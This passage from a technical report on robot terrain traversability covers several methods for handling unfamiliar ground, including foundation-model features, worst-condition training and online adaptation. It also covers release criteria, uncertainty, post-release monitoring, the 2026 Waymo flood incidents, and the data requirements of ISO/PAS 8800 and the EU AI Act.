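| From many places | High even when the model trains only on this condition | Check the labels and sensors, then change the model |

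Reweighting cannot fill a coverage gap, because there are no examples of the missing terrain to weight. SMOTE and cut-and-paste augmentation also need existing examples, the first to interpolate between and the second to cut objects from. If a team cannot record the missing terrain or simulate it properly, it should exclude that terrain from the robot's operational design domain.

After any repair, the team should retest every condition at held-out sites, including the conditions the robot already handled well. Suppose a repair cuts the failure rate on mud by 20 percentage points but raises it on pavement by half a point. The repair reduces total failures wherever the robot makes more than one trip on mud for every 40 on pavement. In District A, which has no mud, it would increase failures.

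## Repairing the model: broader features, better objectives and adaptation

Engineers who cannot collect enough recordings of a terrain such as mud can change how the model learns. They can build it on features learned from a much larger collection of images, change the loss that training minimises, or let the robot keep learning as it drives.

### Features from internet images

A vision foundation model is a large network trained on a very broad collection of images and not for one specific task. SAM (Segment Anything Model), which outlines objects, was trained on 11 million images. Such a network produces a feature, a list of numbers describing the image, for each small patch of a picture. Patches of the same material tend to have similar features even when the light changes. If a robot's recordings contain grass but no straw, the features can still separate straw from rock and place it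 near other dry vegetation. Engineers then need only enough driving data to train a small network that turns features into costs.

These features describe appearance, so they cannot capture terrain properties that are not visible in an image. Firm and soft mud that look the same on the surface will have nearly the same features.

The lack of impassable ground in driving logs can also make a model overconfident, according to *Learning Off-Road Terrain Traversability with Self-Supervisions Only* (Seo, Sim and Shim, 2023). In *V-STRONG*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2023) reduced this problem by training a small network on top of SAM's fixed image network and using SAM's outlines to extend each track to the whole patch of ground around it. They treated points inside the outline as passable and points outside as impassable. On RELLIS-3D, adding the outlines raised the score for separating passable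 from impassable ground from 0.920 to 0.959, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method assumes that a patch that looks uniform is equally passable throughout, which is wrong for a meadow that contains a bog.

They then trained a model on trails in Washington State and applied it to grassy hills in California. A planner using its cost maps had a collision rate of 9.2%, compared with 5.6% for a model trained on the hills. Training the Washington model further on ten examples from the hills cut its rate to 4.8%. The researchers calculated these rates from recorded data, and no vehicle drove the planned routes. They did not try a different image network, so the results do not show how much SAM's features contributed.

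### CRESTE: features, a reward map and marked paths

Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues (2025), in *CRESTE*, combined foundation-model features with a new training objective and tested the result on real streets.

The first stage uses distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce the output of a large one. Here the small network takes a camera image and LiDAR depth and reproduces the features of DINOv2, another foundation model, running 20 times a second on the robot. The second stage places the features on an overhead grid, fills in hidden areas and predicts the height of the ground. It learned to distinguish objects by training on outlines drawn by SAM2, a version of SAM that also handles video.

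Another small network converts the grid into a reward map, where a high reward means a low cost. The network was first trained by inverse reinforcement learning on three hours of expert driving. Such demonstrations don't show why the expert chose a route. If the expert always follows a straight concrete path between a hedge and a lawn, the reason could be a preference for concrete, for straight lines or for keeping away from hedges.

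The last step was to find out which cue mattered. Where the system's planned route differed from the expert's, a program generated ten alternatives by shifting three points on the expert's path sideways. A person looked at the recorded scene and marked the unacceptable ones. A marked path that crosses the lawn, but is just as straight and as far from the hedge, shows that the surface matters. The researchers then retrained the reward map to increase

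J(expert) − [α J(marked) + (1 − α) J(planned)]

where J is the total reward along a path and α was 0.5. With α = 0, the marked paths have no effect. One to five marks per recording were usually enough. Zhang and colleagues call these paths counterfactuals, but here the path changes and the terrain stays the same, unlike in counterfactual testing.

The marks provide examples of bad routes, which driving logs lack, without a robot having to drive them. However, the person judges each path from recorded sensor data and may not recognise mud that is too deep.

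A small wheeled robot drove routes of about 100 m at six places, including residential streets, shopping areas, parks and trails. The training data included only two of the six places. People intervened when the robot left the sidewalk, ignored crosswalk markings or was about to crash.

The paper reports that CRESTE needed 70% fewer interventions than existing methods. It gives the same figure for a different comparison, between CRESTE with and without the marked paths at the familiar places. The separate results for five of the places, which the table averages, show which part brought the gain. In the table, "completed grid" means the second stage, which fills in hidden areas. PACER+G is an earlier method that learns terrain costs and also avoids obstacles by their shape.

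| Version | Interventions per 100 m, two familiar places | Interventions per 100 m, three new places |
|---|---|---|
| PACER+G | 9.1 | 11.7 |
| CRESTE without completed grid or marked paths | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| Completed grid only | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| Marked paths only | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Both | 2.3 | 1.5 |

At the new places, the marked paths cut interventions by 62% without the completed grid and by 79% with it. The completed grid cut them by 32% without the marked paths and by 62% with them. The paper's text gives smaller losses from removing the grid, but its results for each place do not support those figures.

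All four versions of CRESTE used features distilled from DINOv2. With those features alone, the system did about as well as PACER+G, so broad features were not enough to improve navigation. Foundation models may account for part of the grid's gain, because the grid learned from SAM2's outlines. Measuring the full effect of these models would require a version trained without DINOv2 or SAM2.

Researchers used the sixth place to compare sensors and image networks. A camera-only version needed 1.38 interventions per 100 m with distilled features and 1.69 with DINOv2 itself. This difference is smaller than the variation of about 0.9 between runs, so there is no sign that copying the features into a smaller network made navigation worse.

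Each version drove each of the first five routes only twice. CRESTE needed no interventions over about 200 m at one of the new places, but that result is consistent with a true rate as high as 1.5 per 100 m. A longer run, on a 1.9 km route outside the training data, gives stronger evidence. CRESTE needed one intervention on it, while PACER+G needed 48 in 1.3 km before it ran out of time.

PACER+G had trouble with surfaces that were rare in the training data, such as the bumpy mats at crossings, and confused sidewalks with roads that looked similar. The paper does not report CRESTE's interventions by surface, so CRESTE could have a similar weakness that its average does not show.

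### Describing conditions in words

OT-Drive, the off-road model by Zhao and colleagues, addresses a narrower gap, in which each condition appears in the training data but some combinations do not. It uses a network trained to match pictures with written descriptions. From an image, it estimates the weather, time of day and road type separately, then multiplies the probabilities:

P(weather, time, road) ≈ P(weather) × P(time) × P(road)

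If rain has a probability of 0.8, daytime 0.9 and a dirt road 1, the combination of all three has a weight of 0.72. Each combination has one text feature for passable ground and one for impassable ground. The weighted averages of these features, called scene anchors, are the reference points for labelling the image.

The model then compares the anchors with features from the colour image and from a map of which way each surface faces. It matches them by optimal transport, a way of moving one distribution onto another with the least total effort.

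The anchors brought most of the improvement. On unknown combinations, they raised mIoU from 73.1% to 94.1% on ORFD and from 83.5% to 89.3% on ORAD-3D, while adding optimal transport raised mIoU by less than half a point on either dataset. The anchors also raised scores on known combinations by about two points on each dataset. The caution about the small number of unknown scenes applies here too.

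The list of conditions is fixed, so a flooded track has no description unless engineers add one. Pictures of rain and of dirt roads may be enough for a model to find the edge of a wet dirt road, but grip on a wet slope cannot be inferred from grip on a dry slope and on wet flat ground. The researchers tested image labels and did not drive a robot.

*From Language Priors to Field Adaptation* (2026) also starts from language. It represents terrain preferences as reference points in a fixed image-and-language feature space and uses words to set their initial positions.

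### Adapting SAM2 to rough ground

In *SAM-VTP*, Hoefs, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained SAM2 further on simulated drives. Many systems judge each frame separately, so a patch of grass can switch between passable and impassable as the robot approaches. SAM-VTP reduces this switching by using information from the seven most recent frames. It also measures slope, roughness and height with a depth camera, because flat and sloping grass can look the same.

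The researchers scored the overlap between predicted and target costs, with 1 as a perfect match. The frame-by-frame version scored 0.875. Adding depth alone raised this to 0.900, memory alone to 0.894, and both to 0.914. A fully trained SAM-VTP improved most on its frame-by-frame counterpart in vegetated and unstructured settings such as forest and marsh. The test drives took place in the same simulated environments as the training drives, so these scores do not measure performance in new places.

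A small wheeled robot then made 36 runs at two real sites. On rough ground, its planner found no path in 20.6% of attempts with the frame-by-frame model and 3.0% with SAM-VTP. That suggests fewer false alarms, but the planner would also always find a path if a model marked everything as passable. The researchers did not check the real predictions against labels, so the trials do not show whether SAM-VTP missed more hazards. SAM-VTP also did not reliably take the robot further on the rough site, where the chassis caught on tufts of grass.

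### Training for the worst condition

Ordinary training chooses the model settings θ that minimise the average error:

min over θ of Σₖ qₖ rₖ(θ)

where qₖ is condition k's share of the training data and rₖ its error rate. The worst-condition objective ignores the shares and minimises the highest error rate:

min over θ of maxₖ rₖ(θ)

This is the rule of priority for the worst-off, applied to terrain conditions instead of districts. Suppose engineers can choose between two models.

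| Model | Failures on gravel (95% of data) | Failures on mud (5% of data) | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 40% | 2.95% | 40% |
| B | 4% | 20% | 4.8% | 20% |

The average objective selects A and the worst-condition objective selects B. If mud makes up more than about 13% of trips in deployment, B also has fewer failures overall. Below that share, choosing B means accepting more failures in total to protect the people who depend on muddy routes.

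Training cannot minimise rₖ directly, because a count of failures does not change smoothly as the settings change. It uses a smooth measure of prediction error, Lₖ, instead. After each step, the program multiplies each condition's weight by exp(ηLₖ), where η controls the speed of change, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Conditions with high error gain weight, whether they are rare or common. Rebalancing uses fixed weights based on how common each condition is, so a rare condition keeps a high weight even if it is easy.

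Every training example needs a terrain label to assign it to the right Lₖ. A label such as "mud" is too broad if the failures occur only on steep mud. A condition missing from the data has no Lₖ, so this objective cannot fill a coverage gap.

It can also overfit a small condition. A large network may memorise 20 pictures of mud and reduce its training error on them to almost zero. The program then gives more weight to other conditions, although the robot may still fail on 40% of new muddy tracks. One remedy is to add a margin to each condition's error, such as C/√nₖ, where nₖ is its number of examples and C is a constant. The margin is ten times as large for 20 examples as for 2,000, so the small condition keeps some influence. Engineers should also stop training when the highest error on held-out sites stops falling, which requires enough held-out examples of every condition.

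The opposite problem arises when a condition is hard because the sensors cannot distinguish safe from unsafe ground. The model's error on that condition stays high, so the condition keeps most of the training weight while performance on other terrain gets worse.

The argument here for training a navigation system for its worst terrain condition is mathematical. None of the systems described in this section trains this way, so they provide no field evidence for or against the method.

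**Other objectives.** In *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2025), working with robot arms, trained the image network to give similar features to views of the same situation under different lighting, camera angles or clutter, and different features to different situations. Success rates rose by about 40% on average compared with plain imitation. Much of the extra data was still images, which need no recorded actions. In navigation, engineers could treat sunny and shaded gravel as the same situation, but treating wet and dry clay as the same would remove information the robot needs.

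The form of the labels matters too. Hoefs and colleagues compared graded costs with yes-or-no labels. The yes-or-no version scored slightly better on yes-or-no accuracy (0.887 compared with 0.875) but matched the graded costs less well (0.733 compared with 0.914). A planner needs graded costs to weigh a rough patch against a long detour.

### Learning from vibration and slip

Even with a good objective, a fixed model cannot adjust when ground that looks familiar behaves differently. An adapting robot compares its prediction for a patch of ground with its measurements while crossing, then updates the model for the ground ahead.

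*SALON* (Sivaprakasam, Triest et al., 2024) did this with a full-size all-terrain vehicle. For each patch of ground it crosses, the vehicle stores the DINOv2 features, its speed and how much it shook. The measure of shaking combines acceleration with suspension movement, and the researchers tuned it to match a passenger's scores. A statistical model then predicts the shaking on similar ground and sets a speed limit, which rises gradually while the vehicle shakes less than expected.

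Before driving on grass, SALON assigned it too high a traversal cost. Within ten seconds of driving on it, SALON could distinguish smooth grass from rougher vegetation. On recordings from a wheelchair, it learned within five seconds that cobblestones were rougher than the sidewalk.

On the off-road vehicle, the researchers ran five laps of one course with each method. SALON needed three or four interventions, depending on how much shaking they allowed. A system trained in advance on far more data needed four, and the earlier system from *How Does It Feel?* needed 19. At both shaking limits, two of SALON's interventions came on the first lap. Later laps covered the same ground, so they do not show how well the adapted model would do elsewhere. SALON also drove more slowly than the system trained in advance, and its lower speed may have prevented some interventions.

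METAVerse prepares a model for rapid updates. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *METAVerse*, divided about three hours of driving into short pieces. During training, they adjusted the model on eight seconds of driving and scored it on the next eight:

θ′ = θ − η∇L(past 8 s; θ)

choose θ to minimise L(next 8 s; θ′)

The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the error rises fastest, so the first line moves the settings a small step η in the opposite direction. The second line searches for starting settings that improve quickly with such steps. On the vehicle, METAVerse takes three steps using the most recent eight seconds of LiDAR and vibration data.

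On recordings from drives outside the training data, adaptation cut the squared error in predicted cost by 84% on unpaved tracks, 20% on artificial test roads and 10% on grassland.

The method assumes that the next eight seconds will resemble the last eight. At 30 km/h, a robot travels about 67 m in eight seconds and can go from gravel into a bog.

The driving tests took place in simulation. On one course, the vehicle completed 14 of 15 runs without adaptation and all 15 with it. Another course had three new kinds of bump. After driving over all three, the adapting vehicle avoided the two worst, and its average vertical acceleration was about half that of the vehicle without adaptation.

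### The first contact, and forgetting

That experiment also shows the main difficulty with adaptation, since the vehicle had to hit the bumps before it could learn to avoid them. Hitting a bump jolts the vehicle, but driving into a bog may end the run. Vibration can also be misleading, because soft mud causes little of it until the wheels sink. Wheel slip is a better warning there, but the robot can measure slip only after it has driven onto the mud.

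SALON keeps the vehicle off ground whose features are far from all its reference groups. This keeps the vehicle away from strange objects, but it also prevents SALON from learning that some unfamiliar ground is safe. Vibration data provides no examples of trees, so a person marks one tree in advance and the system gives a high penalty to everything with similar features. According to Sivaprakasam and colleagues, an earlier system, Wild Visual Navigation, needs a person to drive the robot over every type of terrain it should use.

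Adaptation can also make the robot worse on ground it handled before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A robot that stores only its latest 1,000 samples and records ten a second would have no samples of gravel left after 100 seconds on grass. SALON discards a sample from the most common combination of terrain type and speed rather than the oldest one. This increased the average difference between stored samples by 21% to 38%. The researchers did not test whether predictions on the earlier terrain stayed accurate.

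*Continual Learning for Traversability Prediction with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation* (2026) presents another way to limit forgetting. A second model generates examples of earlier experience, so past data need not be stored. The method uses the uncertainty of those examples to choose which updates to make. If the generated examples of gravel, for instance, are unrealistic, training on them may not preserve performance on real gravel.

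Engineers can measure forgetting by testing the robot on gravel, letting it adapt to mud, then testing it on gravel again. Suppose adaptation cuts failures on mud from 40% to 25% but raises them on gravel from 10% to 14%. On a farm where 90% of trips cross gravel and 10% cross mud, the overall failure rate rises from 13% to 15.1%. Restoring the original settings when the robot leaves the mud would prevent the extra failures on gravel but discard what the robot had learned about mud.

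### Comparing the repairs

The next table puts the methods on the same basis. The gains use different measures, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Change | Extra data needed | Result on new ground | Effect on familiar ground | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked paths in CRESTE, from Zhang and colleagues | A person's marks on recorded scenes | Interventions fell from 7.2 to 1.5 per 100 m | Fell from 7.7 to 2.3 per 100 m | Real robot on streets and in parks |
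| Scene anchors in OT-Drive, from Zhao and colleagues | Labels for weather, time and road type | mIoU rose by 21 and 6 points on two datasets | Rose by about 2 points on each | Recorded off-road images |
| Further training of V-STRONG, from Jung and colleagues | Ten examples from the new site | Collision rate fell from 9.2% to 4.8% | Not reported | Planner on recorded off-road data |
| Worst-condition training | A terrain label for every example | No result from these studies | May get worse, by design | None in these studies |
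| Adaptation in SALON, from Sivaprakasam and colleagues | One marked tree and seconds of driving on new ground | 3 or 4 interventions in five laps, about the same as a system trained on far more data | Not reported | Real off-road vehicle on one course |
| Adaptation in METAVerse, from Seo and colleagues | The last eight seconds of driving | Squared cost error fell by 10% to 84% on new drives | Not reported | Recorded drives, with navigation in simulation |

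Only the CRESTE tests measured the effect of a single change on a real robot at both new and familiar places. Based on those tests, marked paths are the best-supported repair for sidewalks, at least where a person can recognise a bad route from the recording. The off-road evidence is weaker because OT-Drive's gain was measured on image labels, and the SALON trials compared complete systems, which does not isolate the effect of adaptation.

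The choice of repair should depend on the cause of the failure. Broader features can help when new ground looks different from the ground in the data but similar to something in the images used to train the foundation model. A new objective is worth trying when the data contains the condition but the model still does badly on it. Adaptation suits ground that behaves differently from place to place, provided the first contact is unlikely to trap the robot. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) combines two of these ideas by linking features learned from images of Earth to a rover's records of driving on bedrock, sand ripples and loose gravel.

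A robot that encounters mud of unknown depth needs a way to test the ground before putting its weight on it, or a rule that keeps it out of such mud.

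## Deciding where the robot may operate, and watching it there

No team can record and test all the ground a robot might meet, so some gaps will remain after every repair. Before release, the team has to decide which terrain the robot may cross. The robot also needs a safe response to excluded or unfamiliar ground, because it will sometimes end up there.

### Release criteria

The hypothetical delivery robot failed on 4.25% of its 400 test runs. A 5% limit on the average failure rate would have allowed it onto mud, where it failed on 40% of runs. The limit should instead apply to the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate in each terrain condition. If the robot fails on one of 30 runs over wet grass, the measured rate is 3.3%, but the true rate could be as high as 17%.

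The next table applies a limit of 5% to each condition.

| Condition | Failures | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 5 of 340 runs | 0.6% to 3.4% | Release |
| Gravel | 4 of 40 runs | 4% to 23% | Exclude for now and test more |
| Wet grass | 1 of 30 runs | 0.6% to 17% | Exclude for now and test more |
| Mud | 8 of 20 runs | 22% to 61% | Exclude, and repair before retesting |
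| Flooded track | No runs | None | Exclude |

Under this rule, a condition with too few runs stays excluded because its interval is wide. If the team excluded only terrain it had proved to be bad, it could get wet grass approved by barely testing it.

More runs could still clear gravel and wet grass for operation, since both intervals include failure rates below the 5% limit. On wet grass, 250 new runs with five failures would bring the upper end of the interval down to 4.6%. The team should fix the number of runs in advance. For mud, even the lower end of the interval is far above the limit, so further runs with the same robot would be wasted.

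A 5% limit might suit failures that end with staff collecting the robot. Failures that could injure someone need a much lower limit, which test drives may not be able to confirm. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. A team that cannot do that many runs needs other protection, such as keeping the robot too slow to cause serious injury.

The team should write down which terrain is excluded, how the operator or robot will recognise it, and what will happen when they do. A map can mark an unpaved lane, but it will not show that last night's rain has turned a path to mud. In District B, 30% of requested trips cross mud. If the operator's map identifies nine in ten of these trips, 3% of requests will still send the robot over mud, and 1.2% of all requests will fail there. That is more than the 0.7% of requests that fail on pavement, although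 half of all trips use pavement.

### Noisy measurements and unfamiliar ground

A robot's predictions can be uncertain because its measurements are noisy (aleatoric uncertainty), for example when fog blurs the camera image or tall grass scatters the laser pulses. They can also be uncertain because its training data contained nothing like the ground ahead (epistemic uncertainty). Slowing down to take more measurements can reduce the effect of noise, but even clear images of an unfamiliar surface don't help a model that hasn't learned how that surface behaves.

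One way to separate the two is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points, then compare their answers. Let pₘ be the class probabilities from network m. Their entropy H is 0 when one class has all the probability, and 1 bit when two classes are equally likely. Then

noise = average of H(pₘ)

unfamiliarity = H(average of pₘ) − noise

Suppose four networks predict whether the ground is firm or soft. If all four give each a 50% chance, noise is 1 bit and unfamiliarity is 0, and the robot should slow down and look again. If two are certain the ground is firm and two are certain it is soft, noise is 0 and unfamiliarity is 1 bit, and the robot should avoid the ground or ask for help.

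### Slowing down and taking detours

A robot should be able to stop within the distance d over which it can judge the ground reliably. If t is its reaction time and a its braking deceleration, its speed v must satisfy

vt + v²/2a ≤ d

A robot that reacts in 0.5 s and decelerates at 2 m/s² may travel at up to 5.4 m/s if it can judge the next 10 m. If fog cuts that distance to 5 m, the limit falls to 3.6 m/s. If the ground might also be slippery enough to halve the deceleration, the limit falls to 2.7 m/s.

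To make the planner prefer a detour, engineers can raise the cost of uncertain ground. *ProTrav* does this for LiDAR measurements, which are often noisy or missing. It generates many possible ground surfaces that fit the measurements and calculates the traversal cost on each. If μ is the average cost at a point and σ the standard deviation, the planner uses

cost = μ + 1.645σ

Near a simulated cliff that the LiDAR could only partly detect, the robot succeeded in nine of ten runs on each of two routes. The same planner using only the average surface succeeded in two runs on the first route and none on the second. Averaging the cost over many surfaces, without the σ term that penalizes uncertainty, raised the first route to eight successes but left the second at zero, so most of the improvement on the second route came from the penalty.

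*ProTrav* assesses terrain only by its shape. In one outdoor trial, a robot started too close to a mound of loose soil and chose to drive up its gentler side. A supervisor stopped it because the soil offered too little grip. More accurate measurements of the mound's shape would not have revealed the poor grip.

### TravSUITE: planning for the worse outcomes

Triest and Shaban tested a related method on a full-size all-terrain vehicle. Their network fills in parts of the map that the sensors have not covered (inpainting). It learned this from recordings made later in the same drives, when the vehicle had a better view. For each map cell, it predicts several possible costs and their probabilities.

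The planner then uses the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst part of that distribution. Suppose a cell has an 80% chance of a cost of 0.1 and a 20% chance of a cost of 0.9. Its average cost is 0.26, but the average over the worst fifth of outcomes is 0.9, so the planner tries to avoid it. The planner still scores a cell at 0.26 if that cost is certain.

The system becomes more cautious when the vehicle is moving fast and less cautious when it is slow. Reducing caution at low speed can free a vehicle that has become too hesitant to move, but it could be a mistake if the vehicle is slow because its wheels are sinking.

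The paper reports that inpainting and risk estimation together reduced navigation errors by 80% and increased driving speed by 5%. These percentages come from a few events on one snowy 1.4 km course, at the site that supplied the training data. A simpler system without either feature needed four interventions, including one for a collision, while the full system needed one. The paper appears to count the collision twice to reach 80%, comparing five errors with one. Interventions alone fell by 75%. If the two systems were equally good, five interventions would split at least this unevenly between them 37.5% of the time. The 5% matches the increase in top speed, but average speed rose by only 3.7%.

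Inpainting and risk estimation had different effects on speed. Adding risk estimation to the version with inpainting cut interventions from two to one but lowered the average speed from 4.79 to 4.49 m/s. When tested with traffic cones, which were absent from the training data, the version without risk estimation planned a path through them, while the full system went around them. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and Triest and Shaban describe their uncertainty estimate as rudimentary.

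### Asking for help when it would pay

When the robot finds no safe detour, it can stop and ask for information. Samineni, Thorpe and colleagues (2026), in *When to Ask for Help*, developed a method for deciding when a ground robot should request an overhead map from a drone. The robot's planner tries 128 possible motions over the next four seconds and calculates a score S, roughly the share that would make progress without a collision. If S stays below 0.20 for two seconds, the program recalculates it as if the doubtful cells were clear, and again as if they were blocked. The possible benefit of a map is

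ΔS = max(S_clear, S_blocked) − S

If assuming the doubtful cells are clear would raise the score from 0.15 to 0.60, ΔS is 0.45 and the robot has a reason to request a drone flight. The drone stays on the ground if those cells lie away from all the possible paths, because what the robot assumes about them doesn't change the score.

The paper calls this test counterfactual, meaning that it forecasts whether help would be worthwhile, not that it compares runs on changed terrain. The forecast is optimistic because it uses the better of the two results, however unlikely that result is.

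In simulation, the robot reached its goal in 178 of 180 runs with this method and in 167 using only its own sensors. The gain came entirely from the longest route, where the robot completed all 60 runs with the method and 48 without it. The simulation freed the robot whenever it got stuck, so it could reach the goal even if it had needed help. On the longest route, it got stuck an average of 5.3 times per run without the drone and 2.9 times with it.

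The robot completed 179 runs when the drone mapped continuously and 180 when it mapped the whole route beforehand. The main advantage of asking selectively was therefore shorter flights, which averaged 32 seconds, compared with 256 for continuous mapping and 128 for mapping beforehand. The simulated drone supplied perfect maps, which a real one cannot.

In field trials, the robot made eight requests and received six maps, all of which allowed it to continue. Network problems blocked the other two requests. The researchers counted ten manual interventions in runs without the drone but gave no comparable figure for runs with it, so the number of interventions the drone prevented is unknown. Because requests can be lost, a robot needs somewhere safe to wait when it gets no reply.

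A similar calculation applies to calling a human operator. If a stuck robot takes up an hour of staff time, a call takes up two minutes, and calling always prevents the failure, then calling saves staff time on average when the chance of getting stuck is above 1 in 30. On unfamiliar ground, the robot's estimate of that chance is unreliable, so it should call even if the estimate is low.

Calls also tend to come at the same time. If 100 robots each need a two-minute call once an hour, they occupy an average of 3.3 operators. If a storm raises this to one call every ten minutes, they occupy an average of 20. An organization that cannot provide that many operators should bring robots in before the storm.

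### Confident errors and false alarms

Comparing several networks reveals unfamiliar ground only if they disagree, and networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. In *A Dataset and Experimental Study towards Visual Terrain Classification with OOD Challenges*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues studied how well a model classifies unfamiliar ground, using 7,202 images of ten kinds of terrain at Peking University. The model was right on 98.9% of test images after a random split, but on only 45.8% when some of the test images came from new areas. In those areas, it often mistook grass for gravel or soil.

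They then measured how well five confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones. The best score, which used five networks, achieved 0.96 out of 1 on new recordings from familiar areas, but 0.74 when the test set included new areas. Part of this drop occurs because the measure falls when fewer answers are right. A random score would get about 0.88 in the first test and 0.46 in the second. The best score therefore achieved about two-thirds of the possible improvement over chance in the first test and about half in the second. It was still useful in the second test, but less reliable, and the model made the most errors there.

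Making the robot more cautious catches more of these errors but can also make it useless. Suppose 1% of patches of ground are unsafe, and a detector flags 95% of the unsafe patches and 5% of the safe ones. Among 1,000 patches, it will flag about 10 unsafe and 50 safe patches, so more than 80% of its alarms are false. If a trip crosses 20 safe patches and alarms are independent, 64% of trips will include at least one false alarm. For 95% of trips to have no false alarms, the detector could flag only about 0.26% of safe patches.

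The response to an alarm should therefore depend on how much that response disrupts the robot's work. Slowing down for a few metres causes little disruption, so the threshold for it can be low. Stopping needs stronger evidence, unless the possible harm is severe. Engineers should choose these thresholds using held-out sites, since confidence at familiar places is a poor guide to confidence elsewhere. They should then repeat the release tests with the thresholds in place and count needless stops as failures.

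### Monitoring after release

Operators should record the terrain at every intervention and also on trips without one. Ten interventions on gravel are alarming in 50 gravel trips but much less so in 5,000. If the robot's own model labels the terrain, people need to check a random sample of the images, because a robot that mistakes mud for pavement will record the mud as pavement.

The operator can then compare the actual mix of terrain with the mix assumed at release. Suppose the team expected 10% of trips to cross wet pavement, but 60 of the first 200 trips in November do so. If the 10% estimate were right and trips were independent, the count would usually fall between 12 and 28. The team should recalculate the expected failure rate with the new shares.

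Trips over excluded terrain also matter, because each one is evidence that a map, forecast or sensor failed to keep the robot away. The method of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leaves these trips out because it compares a dataset only with conditions inside the operational design domain, although the researchers note that the range of conditions a vehicle may meet is often broader than that domain.

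A rise in failures on approved terrain should also prompt action. If the true failure rate in a condition is 2%, six or more failures in 100 independent runs would occur only about 1.5% of the time. Seeing that many is a good reason to suspend operation in that condition and investigate. A team that checks many conditions every week needs a stricter threshold.

Confidence scores can give an earlier warning because they need no labels. Zhou and colleagues compared the spread of confidence scores in the training data with the spread in the test data. If cᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of training and test images in confidence band i, the difference is

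D = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/cᵢ)

Larger differences went with larger drops in accuracy (correlations of 0.95 to 0.99), but each correlation came from only four ways of splitting the same dataset. The measure was less dependable for single kinds of ground. For soil, the correlation was only 0.08 with the simplest confidence score.

Some changes call for a retest even if the robot has not yet failed. The first snow can hide kerbs and reduce grip, and a new region may have different soil under the same grass. A release decision should therefore name the seasons, regions and software version that the tests covered. When the robot starts work in a new region, a person should supervise it until it has passed the tests for each condition there.

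### What the 2026 floods reveal

Waymo's driverless cars had a series of documented failures on flooded roads in 2026. On 20 April, floodwater swept an empty car into a creek in San Antonio. Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive that same day, through weather-related controls and map changes, according to NHTSA's recall report. The report calls these restrictions an interim remedy and says Waymo was still developing the final one.

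The restrictions did not prevent a similar failure in Atlanta a month later. More than two inches of rain fell during the afternoon rush hour on 20 May, and an empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road. Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that the flooding began before the official flash flood advisory. One of the newspaper's videographers spent two and a half hours on what should have been a 20-minute journey after another Waymo car got stuck three times.

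The next day, Waymo halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. San Antonio's service had been paused since late April. AJC (2026) later reported that Atlanta's service resumed after a week and that only one car there had needed recovery.

During the San Francisco storm of 18 November, several Waymo cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo suspended the service that day. The following week, it paused the service in advance because of forecast rain and unusually high tides (Newsradio WFLA Orlando, 2026, *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Service Due To King Tides*). Pausing in advance keeps cars from blocking flooded streets, but passengers lose the service.

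These incidents provide little information about training data. In San Antonio, the car detected the water but drove on. The Next Web attributes the incident to a decision system with no hard-stop condition for water, but NHTSA's report does not include that explanation. Either a missing rule or a lack of training examples in which the car should stop could produce this behaviour.

In Atlanta, the timing of the advisory may explain why the weather controls failed to keep the car off the road, but not why the car entered the water. The San Francisco cars may have recognised the floods correctly but had no safe way out, or they may have refused to cross shallow water. Investigators would need the cars' perception records to tell these possibilities apart, and would need to compare models trained with and without flood data to measure the effect of coverage. These cases all involve floods on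 city roads, so they are not evidence about snow, unpaved ground or delivery robots.

### What standards and law ask of the data

ISO/PAS 8800:2024 is an international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. According to a summary by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, its desired properties for data include completeness, representativeness and independence between datasets. Representative data has the same distribution as the environment it describes and is free of biases.

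Representative data can still contain too little rare terrain. The completeness requirement helps more here, but the specification leaves the boundaries between conditions to other standards or expert judgement. A developer could therefore put gravel and mud into one "unpaved" category and call it covered. The specification is not itself a law, and it was written for road vehicles, though makers of sidewalk and off-road robots can borrow its requirements.

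Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the training, validation and test data for high-risk AI systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative. The data must also reflect the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the system will work, as far as the system's purpose requires. A company that trained a delivery robot only in dry District A would struggle to show that its data reflect conditions in muddy District B.

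Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, Article 10 could cover a delivery robot if the AI is a safety component and EU product law requires an outside body to assess the robot. Cars and farm tractors have separate approval laws, so Article 10 does not apply to them directly, but the EU must take the article's requirements into account when writing new rules under those laws.

The 2024 text set 2 August 2027 as the date its rules start to apply to AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028 at the latest. Manufacturers should check the current consolidated law for the date and any change to the machines it covers.
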